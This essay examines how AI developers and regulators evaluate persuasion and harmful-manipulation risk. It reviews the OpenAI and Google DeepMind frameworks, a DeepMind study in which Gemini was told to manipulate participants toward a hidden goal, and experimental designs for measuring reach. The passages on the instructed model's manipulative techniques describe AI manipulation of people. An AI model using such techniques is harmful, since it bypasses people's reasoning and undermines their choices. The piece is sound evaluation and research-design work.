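OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other kinds of capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

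Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks to research. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the framework's first version and wanted other companies to add persuasion to their own frameworks.

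OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, brings back persuasion as "harmful manipulation", a category that includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but not yet from manipulation. For manipulation, it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

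Monitoring can reveal some of the exposure that a laboratory test leaves out. OpenAI's reports on banned accounts, for example, sometimes include how many people saw an operation's posts. But monitoring starts only after release, when the model may already have influenced people. The framework's numerical examples of severe harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident) are also hard to apply to a manipulated election.

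Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations as people interact with it, and if severe harm can reasonably be expected. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory.

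The definition assumes that the interactions happen. Estimating severe harm presumably requires considering how many people the model reaches, but the framework contains no method for doing so. Google DeepMind explicitly considers reach only after a model has crossed the threshold. It then considers the scale of the release, since a small private release may be much less risky than a public one. Below the threshold, it treats the risk as acceptable however many people use the model.

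Google DeepMind's conditions for retesting have a similar gap, because a large increase in the number of users would not trigger a new assessment. The company repeats its capability assessment if a new version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine its earlier conclusion. It may also revise its view of the risk after monitoring how people use the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

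The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks to assess. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach, and the code's description of manipulation includes targeting large populations. But developers have to decide how to measure reach, and they don't have to report results separately for people with different prior attitudes under the code.

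The UK AI Security Institute doesn't release models, so it has mostly contributed research, including the levers experiments and the 2026 comparison with debaters. All of these studies used forced exposure. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed results by prior agreement but discussed exposure only as a limitation.

| Framework or research | Does exposure affect the judgement? | Do prior attitudes? |
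|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Persuasion not assessed | Persuasion not assessed |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Possibly, through monitoring after release | No stated rule |
| Google DeepMind | Explicitly only once a model reaches the threshold | Not in the threshold, but its human study separates opponents |
| EU code of practice | Yes, in general terms | No stated rule |
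| UK AI Security Institute's experiments | No, though the researchers discuss it | Yes, in subgroup results |

### Google DeepMind's human study

Google DeepMind drew on an unusually broad set of experiments to judge Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe nine studies with 10,101 paid participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency.

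Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies this was how to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies it was which of two invented food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- a conversation with Gemini, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques
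- a conversation with Gemini, which had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive
- a set of cards to turn over, with arguments favouring one side

Conversations lasted at least five turns, compared with a minimum of two in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a campaign group.

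The AI did better than the cards on some outcomes in all three domains, with the largest advantage in finance and the smallest in health. In the policy studies, both versions of the AI changed beliefs and increased petition signing more than the cards did, but neither had a detectable advantage on donations. In health, people who talked to the version of the AI that had no manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards.

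Gemini used manipulative techniques more often when instructed to manipulate people, but this usually didn't make it more successful at influencing them. Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight such techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the AI with manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the AI without them. Yet the two versions changed policy views about equally. Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

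These results are hard to compare with the effects described earlier because the cards were themselves one-sided. The study measures how much more the AI persuaded people than a short persuasive text did, so it would understate the AI's total effect if the cards persuaded anyone. Akbulut and colleagues note that the cards worked unusually well in the health studies, which may partly explain why the AI looked weak there.

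They also report odds ratios, which can't go straight into a forecast because the same ratio can represent different percentage-point differences. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of changing sides were twice as high with the AI as with the cards. If 10 per cent of card readers changed sides, about 18 per cent of people who talked to the AI would have done so, a difference of 8 points. If 40 per cent of card readers changed sides, the figure for the AI would be about 57 per cent, a difference of 17 points.

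Akbulut and colleagues accounted for prior attitudes by recording whether people who began on the opposite side from the AI crossed the midpoint, and whether everyone else moved further in the AI's direction. This groups people who began at exactly 50, the midpoint, with the supporters. It also discards much of the information in the scale, because it counts an opponent who moves from 49 to 51 as changed but not one who moves from 10 to 45.

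Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the method without AI but was not significantly more manipulative than earlier models. A comparison like this could miss gradual change. If a test can only detect differences of more than three points and each new model gains two, five generations could add ten points without the test detecting a change from one model to the next.

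Google DeepMind also reports that its methods now focus more directly on expected real-world harm than on capability alone. That seems the right aim, but none of the nine studies measured how many people would choose to talk to a manipulative Gemini. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. That caution is easier to defend than her claim in the same post that the method measures real-world manipulation.

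### Whether reach belongs in the test

One argument for leaving reach out of capability tests is that developers usually test a model before release, when there is no real audience to measure. Reach can also change much faster than persuasiveness. A company might add a model to an app that millions of people already use, or a campaign might find a cheaper way to start conversations. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbot services had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If a developer had judged a model safe because few people used chatbots, that judgement could have become outdated without any change to the model.

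Developers testing for other dangerous capabilities also try to find out the most a model can do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower limit, because better techniques may later get more out of the same model. Google DeepMind tries to give models the kind of tools and computing power that attackers would probably have. A persuasion test like these would use the best available prompt and participants who pay attention. It would be reassuring if even that test found little effect.

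Chen and colleagues argue that ignoring reach could greatly exaggerate the threat. They also think researchers should compare AI with what campaigns already do, since a chatbot adds little if a video gets the same result more cheaply.

Three of the same researchers reached a more worried conclusion in 2026, after finding that newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues wrote that these models pose a potential threat to democratic societies, even though everyone in the experiments had to take part. They were concerned that people increasingly rely on AI agents for political information and that attackers could gain control of those agents. This scenario also depends on reach, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

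Both measurements are useful, but for different decisions. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards can reasonably rely on a capability test, because it may be too late to add them once the model has a large audience. That test is a poor guide for an election authority estimating how many votes a campaign could change. Developers should therefore report capability and reach separately and update their risk estimate when either changes.

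### Why forced exposure doesn't give a maximum

It is tempting to treat a forced-exposure result as the worst case, since everyone receives the message and real campaigns reach far fewer people. In the population formula, each person contributes $D_i\tau_i$ (whether they receive the message, times how far it would move them). If the message moves nobody in the wrong direction, then:

$$D_i\tau_i\le\tau_i\quad\text{for every person, so}\quad\text{average of }D_i\tau_i\le\text{average of }\tau_i$$

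The average on the right is the forced-exposure result for a representative sample. It is an upper limit only if $\tau_i$ is the same in real use as in the experiment, nobody's views shift away from the message, each person has one conversation, and people don't pass the arguments on to others.

The population effect can exceed the forced-exposure effect if people who would react badly stay away. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might move half the population 10 points towards its position and the other half 6 points away. Forcing everyone to talk to it would produce an average effect of 2 points. If only the receptive half chose to talk to it, the average effect across the whole population would be 5 points.

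A conversation may also have more effect in real use than in the experiment. Operators may find a better prompt or train a model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the levers experiments. Familiar assistants and repeated conversations could raise the effect further.

Operators who can choose whom to contact can achieve more than the average effect. In the Massachusetts experiment by Lin and colleagues, strong opponents of the ballot measure moved much further than strong supporters. A campaign with good data could concentrate on people who resemble those opponents.

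For most campaigns, low engagement probably matters more than all of this, and the population effect will be far below the forced-exposure result. But this kind of experiment can't give developers a guaranteed maximum for that effect.

### Four designs and what they measure

The smallest change to current practice is to keep assigning participants to conversations (forced exposure) but report the results by prior attitude. Researchers ask participants for their position and how sure they are of it, group them by their answers, and randomly assign people within each group to a persuasive or neutral conversation. They can then estimate separate effects for people who already agreed, were indifferent or disagreed. This design still covers only people who chose to take part in a study, and it doesn't measure whether they would engage with the persuasive conversation if they had the choice.

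The questions need to let people say they have no opinion. In their second experiment with newer models, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues had 6,157 people choose a side on the minimum wage or college fees for undocumented immigrants, with no neutral option. The chatbots always argued against each person's side. This avoids wasting conversations on people who already agree, but it counts someone who picked a side almost at random as an opponent. A follow-up question about how firmly people held their view would have distinguished these people from real opponents.

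**Reweighting** adjusts a result to a population with a different mix of people. The simplest version multiplies the effect in each group by that group's share of the target population, then adds the results. In an invented example, a sample is 50 per cent aligned, 30 per cent indifferent and 20 per cent opposed, and the effects are 2, 8 and 6 points, for an average of 4.6 points. In a country where the shares are 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the same effects would average 5.6 points.

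As with any reweighting, this corrects only for differences that researchers have measured and that vary within the sample.

In a real example, Chen and colleagues reweighted the estimated effect of a minimum wage advertisement, which fell from 9.7 points to 5.9. They adjusted for ten characteristics, on which the two samples differed only slightly on average. A 39 per cent fall after such small differences suggests that the estimate is sensitive to how researchers adjust it. Its standard error also halved, although weighting usually makes estimates less precise.

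Adjusting for geography may be harder still. Akbulut and colleagues found that Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A researcher with only British data couldn't have corrected for this by giving some British participants more weight.

In a **randomised invitation**, researchers invite a random half of a list to talk to the chatbot and later survey everyone on the list, including people who ignored the invitation. The difference between the two halves' survey answers is the effect of sending invitations, which is what a campaign would want to know. It includes any effect of the invitation itself, such as annoying people.

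Dividing this difference by the share who engaged gives the effect on people who engage when invited. This step assumes that the invitation affects people only by leading them to talk to the chatbot, and that uninvited people don't talk to it. If the invitation contains an argument or puts people off the candidate, the result will be wrong.

The last design is **random assignment after engagement**, often called a placebo design. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Jasjeet Sekhon made the case for it in a 2017 paper on field experiments, and the deep canvassers used a version of it when they talked to some voters about recycling. For a chatbot it would work like this:

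1. Everyone on the list gets the same invitation.
2. When someone replies, software randomly assigns them to a persuasive conversation or to a placebo conversation about something unrelated.
3. The researchers later survey everyone who replied, including people who left early.
4. The difference between the two groups is the effect among people who engage. Multiplying it by the share who replied gives the population effect of the conversations.

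The same invitation has to suit both conversations, such as one about rent control and one about parks. "Do you have a few minutes to talk about life in your town?" would suit either. If the invitation mentioned rent control, people who then got a conversation about parks might leave, and the two groups of survey respondents would no longer be comparable. But a vague invitation may attract different people than a real campaign's invitation would.

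The placebo design also misses any effect on people who see the invitation and don't reply, since they all see the same one.

| Design | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced exposure by prior attitude | Effect on each kind of participant | Who would engage |
| Reweighting | Average effect in a population with a different mix | Differences nobody measured, and who would engage |
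| Randomised invitation | Effect of inviting people, whether or not they engage | Which part comes from the conversation, without further assumptions |
| Random assignment after engagement | Effect on people who choose to engage, and how many do | Effect of the invitation on everyone else |

The experiments described earlier that let some participants choose the chatbot also estimate its effect on people who want to talk to it, but only among people who agreed to take a survey.

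### How many people each design needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a conversation that raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points, from around 50 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect if it exists, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If everyone in the study has a conversation, the number needed in each group is:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.10^2}\approx 390$$

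The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The two 0.5s are the shares of people who support and don't support the policy, which determine how much individual answers vary. The 0.10 is the effect, and because it is squared, an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people.

If only 1 per cent of people accept a randomised invitation to talk, the invited and uninvited groups differ by an average of 1 per cent of 10 points, or 0.1 points. That is a hundredth of the original effect, so each group has to be 10,000 times as large to detect it as reliably.

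In the placebo design, the researchers count answers only from people who had a conversation, so the difference is still 10 points. They need about 390 people in each group, or 780 in all. If 1 per cent of those invited engage, that takes about 78,000 invitations.

| Design | Difference to detect | People whose answers are needed | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced exposure | 10 points | 780 (390 per group) | None |
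| Randomised invitation | 0.1 points | 7.8 million (3.9 million per group) | 3.9 million |
| Random assignment after engagement | 10 points | 780 (390 per group) | 78,000 |

More generally, if a share $p$ of people engage, the randomised invitation needs $n/p^2$ people in each group, while the placebo design needs $2n/p$ invitations in all. At 10 per cent engagement, the randomised invitation needs about 39,000 people per group and the placebo design about 7,800 invitations in all. Reweighting isn't in the table because it reuses data from another experiment. It often needs a larger sample, though, because people with high weights count for more in the estimate.

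Surveying 7.8 million people isn't feasible. Randomising invitations could still be a practical way to measure effects on turnout in countries such as the United States, where official records show who voted but not whom they voted for.

The figure of 78,000 invitations is also optimistic, because it is only enough if everyone who replies goes on to answer the survey. If only half do, the number doubles to about 157,000. If the conversation raises support by 2 points instead of 10, which is plausible given the available estimates of how much effects shrink in the field, the test needs about 2 million invitations even if everyone who replies answers the survey.

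Measuring effects separately by prior attitude also requires more people. At the engagement rates in the hypothetical campaign, detecting a 10-point effect in each group would take about 26,000 invitations to aligned people, 157,000 to indifferent people and 392,000 to opposed people. If researchers invited people at random and 30 per cent of the population were opposed, they would need about 1.3 million invitations to include enough opposed people.

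Surveying people before inviting them would tell the researchers which group each person belongs to. It would also halve the number of people they need if earlier answers explained half of the variation in later ones. However, people who agree to a survey may be more willing than others to talk to a chatbot, so the engagement rate might not match that of the general public.

### What to report

A useful report would show each part of the forecast separately, as in this table. The numbers are invented. The group sizes, effects and engagement rates come from the earlier hypothetical campaign, but here the effect fades at different speeds in different groups.

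| Group | Share of population | Effect among those who engage, points | Engagement | Retention after three months | Contribution to the population effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 30% | 2 | 3% | 50% | 0.0090 |
| Indifferent | 40% | 8 | 0.5% | 30% | 0.0048 |
| Opposed | 30% | 6 | 0.2% | 15% | 0.0005 |
| **Everyone** | 100% | – | 1.16% | – | **0.0143** |

The last column multiplies the four before it. Opposed people contribute less than 4 per cent of the total, although a conversation moves them three times as far as it moves aligned people. From the effects alone, the chatbot would seem good at winning over opponents. Including the other columns also lets readers replace any figure they doubt and see how much the total changes.

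Each figure needs a confidence interval, particularly for the opposed group, which will usually be the smallest. Researchers should also state what the control group did, since an effect measured against one-sided cards isn't comparable with one measured against a neutral chat. They should define engagement, because counting people who write one word can give a much higher rate than counting people who reply twice. They should also report the channel used to reach people, because a text from a stranger and an app that people already use will produce very different engagement rates.

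None of the published AI persuasion studies described so far fills in every part of this table. Chen and colleagues came closest in 2025 by measuring effect, retention and engagement. But they didn't measure engagement by prior attitude, and the people who answered their advertisements weren't the people whose opinions they followed for five weeks.

Before release, a developer could fill in the effect column using forced-exposure experiments, and ask participants to return after a few months to measure how much of the effect remains. It would have to use a range of assumptions for the engagement column until people outside the company could use the model. A placebo experiment after a limited release could replace some of these assumptions with data.

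### Consent and its limits

The engagement column is hard to fill in because people must be free to ignore the message, but research ethics normally requires their consent to take part. An invitation explaining that a chatbot will try to change their minds for a study will attract different people from a campaign's invitation and prepare them for what follows. The Zurich researchers left out the explanation altogether in their Reddit study.

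Akbulut and colleagues used a compromise that works for paid participants. Participants knew they were in a study, but the researchers gave them a false purpose for it, such as testing a new investment platform. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had really happened, then had to pass a quiz on it.

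A field experiment could first recruit a survey panel, as the canvassing researchers did. Panel members would agree to answer questions over several months and to receive occasional messages from the researchers' partners, some of which might try to persuade them. Weeks later, they could receive an invitation from a chatbot, which they would be free to ignore. People would choose both whether to join the panel and whether to accept the invitation, but the experiment would exclude anyone who refuses to join panels.

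The placebo design is also easier to justify because it influences fewer people. With a 10-point effect, it would persuade about 39 of the 390 people in the persuasive group. The randomised invitation would produce 39,000 persuasive conversations and about 3,900 extra supporters, enough to decide a close local election. Researchers could reduce this risk by having half of the chatbots argue for each side, or by choosing an issue with no upcoming vote.

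Some conditions can't be tested fully even with consent. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't defensibly cause participants real harm to measure it, so they used small bonuses and invented products. King writes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible.

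If researchers deceive participants and explain the deception at the end of the session, as Akbulut and colleagues did, they can't measure how long the effect would have lasted. But if they wait three months to explain it, some participants will spend that time believing something a chatbot persuaded them of under false pretences. For a follow-up that long, it would be better to use a chatbot that makes only accurate claims and to tell participants from the start that it may argue for one side.
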